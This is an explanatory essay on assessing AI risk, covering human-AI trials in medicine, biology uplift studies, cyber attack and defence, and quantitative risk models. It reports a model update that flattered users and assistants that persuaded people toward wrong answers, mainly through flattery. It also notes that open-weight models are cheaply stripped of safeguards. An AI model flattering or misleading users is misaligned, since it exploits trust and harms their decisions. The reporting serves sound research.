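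These correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common. If two careful people independently give an event a 10% chance and it then happens, both forecasts are 90 percentage points too low. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that even independent models will tend to fail together on difficult questions. Excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence. Comparing the models with human experts on the same questions would be more informative. Forecasting also differs greatly from scheduling operations, so an assessor should not simply apply these values to hospitals.

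When several organisations' systems make the same errors, people can suffer even if no system breaks down. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off. If one bank's model wrongly rejects a loan applicant, she can try another bank, but this won't help if the second bank uses the same model.

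### How wide use exposes faults

Wide use also has a large advantage, because somebody soon runs into even a rare fault. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but would occur about 1,200 times in a week of ChatGPT use. If one affected user in a hundred complained, OpenAI would receive about 12 reports. A hospital that built its own model might not notice a fault that rare for years. A developer that hosts its model can also repair it for everybody at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

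The benefit depends on people noticing the failure. Users had no reason to complain about flattery they enjoyed, and a patient who gets a slightly wrong dose may never find out. Some harm also can't be undone by the time someone first reports it. If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Outsiders learn less from wide use than developers do. OpenAI acknowledges that real conversations are the most informative evidence about how a model behaves, but that independent researchers generally cannot see them because they are private. Public collections of conversations are a partial substitute. When OpenAI repeated its simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, one such collection, its predictions were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

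The limited first release suggested earlier would give a developer some of the benefit at lower risk. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had an update for a week, they would have about 12 million conversations with it. If none of those conversations contained a failure, the rule of three would put the upper limit on expected failures at full scale at 300 a week, compared with 360,000 after 10,000 tests without a failure. This estimate requires someone to check the conversations for the failure. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group of users first, but mainly measured whether they liked it.

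## How do people change the risk, by relying on a system or by misusing it?

A limited release shows how people use a model, which testing the model alone cannot show. The same model can score very differently on its own answers and on what people achieve with its help. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that armed forces need evidence of both, because a system that works well in isolation may still confuse its operators.

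A model's score when tested alone and the score of people using it don't predict each other. A person using the model will do worse than it would alone if they leave out an important fact or ignore a correct answer, but can do better if they catch its mistakes or have a practical skill it lacks.

### A trial of medical advice

The best-known comparison is a randomised trial led by Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some participants used an AI model, while a control group used whatever they would normally rely on, such as a web search or their own judgement, according to the University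 of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ (*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, 2026). The researchers also gave them the full scenarios with no participant involved. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) reports the results.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
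| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people who used AI did no better than the control group, so the trial found no benefit from the models.

The researchers studied about 30 of the conversations in detail. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from the users, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. The models also made mistakes, such as giving an emergency number with too few digits. Two participants described the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one wrote of the "worst headache ever" and the other of a "terrible" headache. The model told the first to go to hospital and the second to lie down in a dark room. Many replies mixed good and bad suggestions,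 and users struggled to tell them apart.

A simple calculation shows how these losses add up:

chance of the right answer = chance that the user describes enough × chance that the model then names the condition × chance that the user picks it out

If the three chances were 60%, 95% and 60% (both 60% values are invented), people would be right 34% of the time, about as often as in the trial. A perfect model would raise that only to 36%. A model that asked good questions, so that 90% of users described enough, would raise it to 51%.

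Doctors learn to ask follow-up questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's own account agreed with the final one in 66 cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that language models may be worse at asking these questions because their early training teaches them to continue a text, not to notice what is missing from it. OpenAI told reporters that its current models ask a follow-up question about six times as often as the earlier version.

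OpenAI also objected that it had retired the model in the trial and that its newer ones answer health questions much better. That is probably true, but the old models already identified 94.9% of the conditions when tested alone, so answering the criticism would require repeating the trial with people. Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out that participants were asking about invented patients and might have described their own symptoms differently.

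### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces the concept to research on aviation, medicine and the military, where researchers explained the bias by how people divide their attention. Language models may strengthen it because they explain their advice fluently, even when the advice is wrong.

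Knowing about AI does not protect people from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. Because no group worked without AI, the trial does not show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

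Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial in which 72 physicians saw suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Some also saw a traffic light showing how accurate each suggestion was likely to be, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings behind the traffic light. They could often detect errors that researchers had planted, but they might give a green light to a mistake that language models tend to share.

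People can also learn from experience which advice to trust, if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant in five successive conversations. Some assistants had always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people could not tell the two apart.

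The questions were difficult. Students in a pilot study answered only 47% of them correctly when given two options. People who know more about a subject may be harder to mislead. But the experiments still suggest a problem for medical and legal advice, where a user may not discover a mistake for months, if ever. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, which makes the excessive praise in OpenAI's GPT-4o update seem like more than a problem of tone.

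How often over-trust does harm also depends on how often the system is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI tool in which users harmfully adopted a wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the tool was wrong only 120 times, so users harmfully adopted one in ten of its errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much higher rate with a different tool, with pathologists giving up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in only 29. A hospital with a less accurate tool therefore cannot assume its rate would be as low as 0.2%.

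Under-trust is harder to notice than over-trust, because the harm comes from ignoring good advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised trial, although GPT-4 did well alone. In two later trials, AI helped physicians, but physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. Browne and Bailey report that military operators have both over-trusted and under-trusted automation, depending on how a system presented its advice and what feedback it gave.

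### How much is a human check worth?

Companies often make a risky system acceptable on paper by having a person check its output. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and the person misses one error in ten, only 1% of outputs contain an error that gets through. The calculation depends on how often the person misses an error when the system is wrong. Assessors are more likely to know how often the person is wrong in general, and that figure can be much too low.

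In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources given by an AI assistant called CORA, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Readers can also use the published counts to separate the questions that CORA got right from those it got wrong.

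| | CORA right | CORA wrong | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 644 | 92 | 736 |
| Physician wrong before seeing CORA's answer | 171 (27%) | 44 (48%) | 215 (29%) |
| Physician wrong afterwards | 67 (10%) | 61 (66%) | 128 (17%) |

CORA was wrong in 12.5% of the 736 decisions, and the physicians, working alone, were wrong in 29%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 27 decisions. But both were wrong in 44 even before the physicians saw CORA's answers, probably because some questions were hard for everyone. After they saw them, the number rose to 61, because CORA's wrong answers led physicians to abandon 17 correct ones. The physicians therefore failed to catch more than twice as many of CORA's errors as they would have if the errors were independent.

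The sources that CORA displayed strongly influenced physicians. When physicians thought that a source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they kept it in 23 of 25. These groups are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have concerned harder questions. But the result suggests that citations, which developers add to make a system easier to check, may also make its wrong answers more convincing.

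The physicians would have done better still if they had known when to trust CORA. CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians were with its help. Choosing the right answer whenever either the physician or CORA had it would have raised accuracy to 94%. About half of the physicians' remaining errors came from keeping a wrong answer when CORA was right, so simply telling them to be more sceptical of CORA could do harm as well as good.

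In practice, a check may be even less independent than in this study, because many reviewers see the system's answer before forming an opinion and may have hundreds of cases to get through. A hospital could test how well its own check works by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also have reviewers judge a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer.

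### Do people lose skill?

A person who checks AI output needs to be able to do the work without AI. Routine use of AI could weaken that ability, which would make the checks less reliable over time and leave people less prepared if the system fails.

The most discussed evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The ASCO Post reports that the study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of those done before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of those done afterwards. The 95% interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. If an outage forced doctors to do 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, a fall of this size would mean they found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients, with a range of 16 to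 105 across the interval.

The doctors may not have lost any skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become much worse. An earlier randomised trial found that the same class of AI did not improve detection.

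Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about cause, but over much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked people to solve fraction problems and gave one group access to GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. Part of that gap may have arisen because the researchers excluded weak participants from the control group but could not identify all the weak participants in the AI group, who had AI to help them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test of ability beforehand, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%.

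People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, nearly as many as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference might reflect their motivation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had requested help did worse once it was no longer available, and their performance with AI overstated what they could do alone. An employer who judges staff by their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate their ability to work without it.

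These sessions lasted minutes, so they are better evidence of missed practice than of the loss of an established skill. Good design can also reverse the effect. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that, among 7,200 students, those whose own instructors designed the AI tools learned more, as measured by supervised exams without AI. On present evidence, an assessor should treat skill loss as a plausible hazard whose size depends on how people use the system. Hospitals and airlines could find out more by regularly testing their staff without AI.

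### A laboratory trial with novices

The risk of misuse also depends on how well people perform with a model's help, but here better performance means more risk. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, so a novice with a model might be able to carry out dangerous laboratory work. Researchers test this in uplift studies.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus. All had the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with the developers' safety filters switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with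 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The group with AI would have been ahead if two more of its members had succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

By Bayes' theorem, such a result should change an assessor's mind only a little. Suppose the assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that AI doubles the odds or has no effect. A trial like this one will find no significant effect 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds, and about 95% of the time if it has no effect. The result therefore raises the probability of no effect from 50% to only 60%. The trial is better evidence against a tripling of the odds, which it had a 73% chance of detecting. If the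 assessor instead starts out thinking a tripling and no effect equally likely, the result raises the probability of no effect to 78%.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a more than twofold improvement. People with AI also got further through nearly every stage of the work, but this did not reliably lead to success at the end.

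It is hard to say which of these values would be dangerous, because small gains can multiply over the steps of a project. If someone has to succeed at three independent tasks and AI makes success at each 1.42 times as likely, the project becomes 2.9 times as likely to succeed. At the ends of the interval, the factor would be 0.4 and 18. These figures are only illustrative, because real tasks aren't independent. A careful person tends to succeed at all of them. The trial also left out some necessary work, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

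Results differ greatly when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is about a 3.4-fold increase; the paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Novices with AI often did about as well as the models alone, unlike the public in the Oxford trial. The test questions already contained the information a model needed, whereas patients had to supply it. In a laboratory, a novice also needs manual skill and has to recognise when something has gone wrong. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

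The models tested were from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. METR's time horizon for the leading models has since grown from about three hours to about a working week. That measure concerns software, so it doesn't show how much better a novice would now do at a laboratory bench, but the old result may no longer hold. People may also have become better at using AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. It also cites work indicating that current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus, but such a demonstration is no substitute for comparing novices with and without AI. No randomised laboratory trial with the models of 2026 seems to have been published.

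The trial is reasonable evidence that access to a mid-2025 model did not make most novices competent at laboratory work. It is weak evidence about the few determined people with some training, who matter more to the risk. This is why some developers add safeguards when they cannot rule out a meaningful effect.

### Why adversaries are harder to model than accidents

Attackers look for the place and time at which defences are weakest. Their successes are therefore not chance events like the failures of a pump, and an average is a poor guide to what they will achieve. Suppose each of 100 hospitals independently has a 2% chance of having a serious flaw in its network. An attacker who tries one hospital at random has a 2% chance of finding a flaw, but one who can examine all 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one. AI agents can increase the damage even if they are no more skilled than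 a human attacker, because they make it easier to examine many targets.

Attackers also respond to safeguards. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says the best-guarded commercial models have quite strong but imperfect protection. He expects a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve a poorly guarded or open-weight model. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars at most, and people have already uploaded to Hugging Face about 15,000 altered versions that should refuse no requests.

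Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 99% of malicious users, but 80% of the users they stop switch to an open-weight model that is 90% as useful to them. Misuse then falls by only about 28%, even though the safeguards worked as well as they did in testing. The 80% and 90% are invented, and no test of the developer's own model can provide the real figures. To estimate them, an assessor would have to know what alternatives are available and how much trouble attackers will take to get them.

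Factors other than knowledge may hold attackers back. Many people who could do great harm have no wish to, and others lack money, materials or patience, or fear arrest. If 90% of the people who want to carry out a certain attack already know how, an AI that could teach all the rest would increase the number who know by only 11%, whereas if only 1% know how, it could increase that number a hundredfold. The same test result can therefore imply a very different change in risk for a common type of fraud than for a biological weapon.

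Past attacks provide limited evidence about the risk of misuse. Casper says that somebody consulted AI models about toxic compounds for an attack in India. Even if investigators had the full conversations, they would still have to judge whether the attackers could have found the same information elsewhere. A long period without an attack is also ambiguous, because attackers may be unable, unwilling or still preparing.

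### Who gains in cyberspace?

In cybersecurity, an agent can carry out many of the steps itself, so a user's lack of skill provides less protection than it does in a laboratory. No human user directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But defenders can use the same agents, and people disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more.

Those who expect attackers to gain point out that an attacker needs only one flaw to break in, while a defender has to find and repair them all. Attackers can also try a new tool at once, but a hospital has to check that a repair won't disrupt its other systems. Casper considers models such as Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol superhumanly good at finding flaws and at persistent attacks. He estimates that open-weight models trail the leading ones by about six months, so by around Christmas 2026 criminals may have comparable abilities that nobody can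 monitor. He expects a shock to cybersecurity, though not necessarily a permanent one.

Defenders may have an advantage because they can search their own code before releasing it, with full access to documents and systems that outsiders can't see. A single fix can protect everyone who uses the software. Developers can also give trusted defenders a powerful model before anyone else, which would make Casper's six months a head start for them.

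How much that head start is worth depends on the speed of repair. If defenders find the same flaws as attackers and repair half of those that remain every *H* months, the share left after *t* months is

2^(−t/H)

After six months, 12.5% of flaws remain if their half-life is two months, and 71% remain if it is a year. A large software company that updates its products automatically may be close to the two-month case, and a small hospital with old equipment closer to the one-year case. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different organisations. New software also brings new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching after the first repairs.

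An assessor could test these claims by measuring how long each type of organisation takes to install a fix for a security flaw, and how soon attackers exploit the flaw once it is public. Hacking benchmarks cannot test them, because a tool gets the same score whether an attacker or a defender uses it.

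## What happens when the uncertainties are combined in one estimate?

An assessor may have estimated how many criminals will use a new AI model, how often their attacks will succeed and how quickly hospitals will repair the flaws these attacks exploit. To combine these figures into one estimate of harm, assessors usually use a risk model, which is a causal chain from hazard to harm with an estimate attached to each step.

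It is easy to multiply the best estimates but harder to work out how uncertain the product is, because that uncertainty depends on whether the separate estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

### From a scenario to a simulation

The organisation SaferAI set out a procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The assessor chooses a scenario, divides it into factors and estimates the risk without AI. The assessor then picks indicators, such as benchmark scores, and estimates how each factor changes as the scores rise. A computer simulation combines these estimates.

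Murray and colleagues applied this procedure to cyberattacks. Each of their nine scenarios specifies an attacker, a target and a method. In one, criminal groups of about ten people exploit flaws in internet-facing software to break into companies with 75 to 250 employees. They copy each company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The table gives the estimates for this scenario, assuming AI is no real help to the groups.

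| Factor | Best estimate | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | Estimated number of criminals who rent ransomware, narrowed to those who fit the scenario |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Staff time per attack, past successes and the income a group needs |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | A separate range for each step | Nine steps from break-in to encryption |
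| Damage per success | $815,000 | Ransom: $50,000 to $400,000; recovery: $0.3 to $1.5 million | Mainly industry surveys |

The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They estimated that attackers get into the network in 60% of attempts, get their code to run in 50% of those cases, and gain higher access rights in 70% of what remains. After six more steps, 6.4% of attempts are left. Multiplying is correct here because each percentage applies only to attempts that succeeded at the step before. The total damage is

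10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different specialists. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario for comparison. To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation.

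With the simulated experts and the AI models of 2025, the most likely damage in the ransomware scenario was $103 million a year. The 90% range ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. The most likely value is only slightly higher than the $102 million without AI, but the two can't be compared directly because the $102 million is a simple product of best estimates.

### How the range grows

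The simpler cyber example from earlier can show where such a wide range comes from. With the new AI model, 1,000 attackers each make 40 attempts a year, 1.5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $50,000 of damage, for a total of $30 million a year. A fifth factor is the share of this damage that remains after defenders respond to the new model. If that share is 30%, the damage is $9 million, slightly less than the $10 million before the model's release.

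Suppose each of the five figures is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower, and each has a 90% interval that spans a factor of 10. The number of attackers, for example, probably lies between about 320 and 3,200. Suppose also that each factor follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A value three times too high is then as likely as one three times too low. The 90% interval of the product spans a factor of

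10^√(5 + 20ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of any two factors.

| Correlation between factors | 90% interval spans a factor of | 90% interval | Median | Mean | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 170 | $0.7 million to $118 million | $9 million | $31 million | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 7,500 | $0.1 million to $780 million | $9 million | $355 million | 4% |
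| 1 (move together) | 100,000 | $28,000 to $2.8 billion | $9 million | $4.1 billion | 9% |

All three rows use the same five ranges. When the factors are independent, a high value for one is usually offset by a low value for another, and the chance that all five lie above the top of their 90% intervals is about one in 3 million. When they move together perfectly, it is one in 20. Dependence matters more than any single factor. Learning the exact number of attackers would narrow the range for independent factors only from 170 to 100, whereas raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 widens it to 7,500.

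The mean exceeds the median because the damage can rise above the median by far more than it can fall below it. A tenth of the median is $8.1 million lower, while ten times the median is $81 million higher. The mean is 3.4 times the median when the factors are independent and more than 450 times when they move together. An assessor would therefore conclude that the new AI model slightly reduces the damage if they reported the median, but at least triples it if they reported the mean.

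When the factors move together, the mean is $4.1 billion, which is above the top of the 90% interval. Half of that mean comes from cases with a combined probability of about one in 4,300. In those cases, each factor is more than 11 times its median, which implies the impossible result that more than 300% of the damage remains after the defenders' response. Capping the remaining share at 100% lowers the mean to about $1.5 billion without changing the median or the 90% interval. The mean can thus depend mostly on extreme cases for which the assessor has almost no evidence.

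Murray and colleagues avoid impossible values by using distributions with upper limits, but someone still has to choose those limits. They acknowledge that damage per attack probably has rare, catastrophic values that people find hard to account for when estimating an average. They suggest estimating those extremes separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

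### Why the factors may move together

The pace of progress is a common cause of the uncertainties in AI risk. If AI improves faster than expected, agents can carry out more of an attack unsupervised, which raises the number of attempts and their chance of success. Companies will also give AI models more tasks, so each break-in can do more damage. Hospitals and banks will have had less time to repair flaws and train their staff. An assessor who underestimated the pace would probably have underestimated the risk from all of these factors.

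Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that AI models' abilities also tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. They write that most current risk models assume that factors are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and developers of all three methods discussed here co-wrote it.

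The assumption that factors are independent persists partly because modelling their dependence takes so much work. Five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45, and each pair may need its own correlation. These correlations are also uncertain, so adding them can make a risk model less reliable. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to neglect dependence.

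Some dependencies make the range narrower. Better AI can help defenders as well as attackers, and criminals who prepare each attack carefully may do more damage per success but make fewer attempts. If errors in those two factors cancelled out exactly and the other three were independent, the range in the worked example would shrink from 170 to 54. Similarly, in the ransomware estimate, Murray and colleagues derived one of their figures for the number of attempts by dividing past successes by an assumed success rate of 10%. If the true rate is lower, the groups must have made more attempts for the same number of successes, so the two errors partly cancel.

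A rough check of the published results suggests that the simulation treated the four factors as almost independent. For recovery costs, which make up most of the damage, the tops of the factors' 90% ranges are about 16, 8, 34 and 7 times the bottoms. If the factors were lognormal and independent, the same ratio for their product would be about 200, and if they moved together it would be about 29,000. The ratio in the simulation was about 220.

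This is surprising at first, because the researchers drew all the factors from one expert at a time, which should preserve the views of an expert who is pessimistic about everything. But the five simulated experts all came from one AI model, and their answers varied less than those of the human experts. Benchmark scores influence several factors, but they could not make them vary together because the researchers held the scores fixed for each result.

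In the ransomware scenario, human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in risk than those of the simulated experts, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The average of the human experts' results also lay above the middle half of the distribution, as it does in the worked example even when the factors are independent. The two groups mostly agreed on the chances of success but disagreed on quantities such as the number of attackers.

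The difference between the mean and the median also affected the comparison with a world without AI. In the simulation, the AI models of 2025 reduced the expected damage in two of the nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to cause friction for skilled attackers. But the experts' ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than those in the estimates without AI, and this alone lowers the mean. In the worked example with independent factors, narrowing each interval from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 would reduce the mean from $31 million to $12 million without changing any of the medians. The apparent reduction is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

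### A network with a common cause

A Bayesian network can directly represent a common cause such as pace. It consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and tables that give the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes.

Suppose a loss of more than $1 billion requires three conditions: criminals have capable agents, many companies depend on the same vulnerable system, and repairs come too late. Fast and slow progress are equally likely. Each condition has an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, so each has a 50% chance overall. An assessor who multiplied the three overall chances would get 12.5%. The network gives

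0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

If the assessor then learns that criminals do have capable agents, this is also evidence that progress is fast, so the other two conditions become more likely. The chance of the loss rises to 52%, whereas with independent conditions it would rise only to 25%. (The probabilities are invented.)

Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal, developed earlier by some of them, to set risk thresholds with such networks. The network would estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat exceeds a limit, and exceeding that limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The network includes defences, whereas Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. An assessor who disagrees could change the probabilities for the defences and see how much the result changes.

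These networks can quickly become unmanageable. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, and there is little data to fill them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show defenders responding to attackers, who then change their methods. An assessor can add a separate set of variables for each month, but this multiplies the number of estimates needed. Jackson and colleagues mention simpler options, such as frequently replacing the whole risk model or simulating individual attackers and defenders.

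### Scenarios that nobody chose

Even if the correlations are correct, a combined estimate is incomplete when an important scenario is missing. Murray and colleagues narrowed each of their scenarios to make the estimates more accurate, and they warn that the results do not add up to the total cyber risk. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can be enough to show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable.

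The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) has developed a more systematic search for possible harms, adapted from a method used in the nuclear and aerospace industries and described in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). An assessor first lists a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor then traces paths from these features to possible harms, and also works backwards from the harms. In the cyber example, an assessor who starts from a hospital that cannot open its records could work back to an agent that deletes them by mistake, a case that the nine misuse scenarios exclude.

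Wisakanto and colleagues ask the assessor to place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in 100, because there are too few past cases to support exact probabilities. The assessor records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

The bands express the uncertainty of each estimate better than a single figure would, but they don't show whether the estimates depend on each other. If likelihood and severity each have a lognormal 90% interval spanning a factor of ten, the interval for their product spans a factor of about 26 when they are independent and 100 when they are perfectly correlated. The method also relies on the assessor's imagination, since a list of features can prompt someone to think of a harm but can't guarantee that they will.

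### Can anyone check a risk model?

Nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI risk against records of past catastrophes, as insurers can with a model of flood damage, because the catastrophes have not happened and a purpose of the risk models is to help prevent them. The workshop participants did not agree on what could replace this check.

Even data on actual damage might do little to show whether the factors are independent or move together. Suppose the worked example is a forecast for next year and the true damage turns out to be $20 million. That result is only about twice as likely if the factors are independent as if they move together. Someone who had considered the two equally likely would raise the probability of independence from 50% to about 67%, even though the mean damage is $31 million if the factors are independent and $4.1 billion if they move together. In practice, nobody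 would know the damage so exactly, because many victims of cybercrime never report their losses.

Parts of a risk model are easier to check than the whole. Researchers could run an uplift study with novice hackers and compare the results with the experts' estimates of the chance of success. The study would not test how many people become attackers.

Murray and colleagues made a different partial check on their estimate for ransomware without AI. That estimate implies that the ten groups collect about $20 million in ransoms a year. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this business earned similar amounts, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The analysis company Chainalysis put worldwide payments in 2024 at $813 million. This makes the starting point more plausible, but the figure of 3,000 comes from the researchers' own assumptions, and the check does not test the effect of AI.

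Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models with different structures and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Agreement among the risk models is weak evidence that they are right if they share a benchmark and simulated experts, just as it is when copies of one AI model check one another's work. Simulated experts are a particular problem because an AI model then helps estimate the danger of systems like itself.

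A risk model still needs updating after it has passed a check. Most participants thought a major change in the evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a new type of attack, should trigger an update, and that a fixed schedule was not enough. An assessor can prepare for this by recording the assumption behind each factor. In the ransomware scenario, for example, a sharp fall in the share of victims who pay would require a new estimate of the damage per successful attack.

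### Are the numbers worth having?

People often object that numbers make guesses look like measurements. Some workshop participants worried that a very detailed risk model can give a false sense of accuracy. For example, suppose an assessor's estimate of the chance of success is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the assessor splits it into ten equally uncertain steps whose ranges multiply to the same factor of ten. If the simulation treats the errors in the steps as independent, the range shrinks to a factor of about two, although the assessor has learned nothing.

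The worked example supports the objection to single numbers. From the same five ranges, an assessor could report $9 million, $31 million or $4.1 billion. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know how much it depends on whether the assessor used the median or the mean, and on what they assumed about correlation.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that anyone who refuses to give a number still makes an estimate without stating it. Numbers also show where people disagree. In the worked example, two assessors could both call the risk "moderate" while one expects $31 million of damage and the other $355 million. If they publish their risk models, a reader can see that they agree on all five factors and disagree only on whether the factors are correlated.

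A range with its assumptions stated is therefore better than either a single number or a word such as "moderate". How useful it is depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues observe that two risk models can give very different totals and still rank safeguards in the same order. In the worked example, a safeguard that halves the number of attempts halves the mean in every row of the table, while one that stops a tenth of the attackers reduces it by a tenth. If the two cost the same, the assessor can recommend the first without knowing the correlation.

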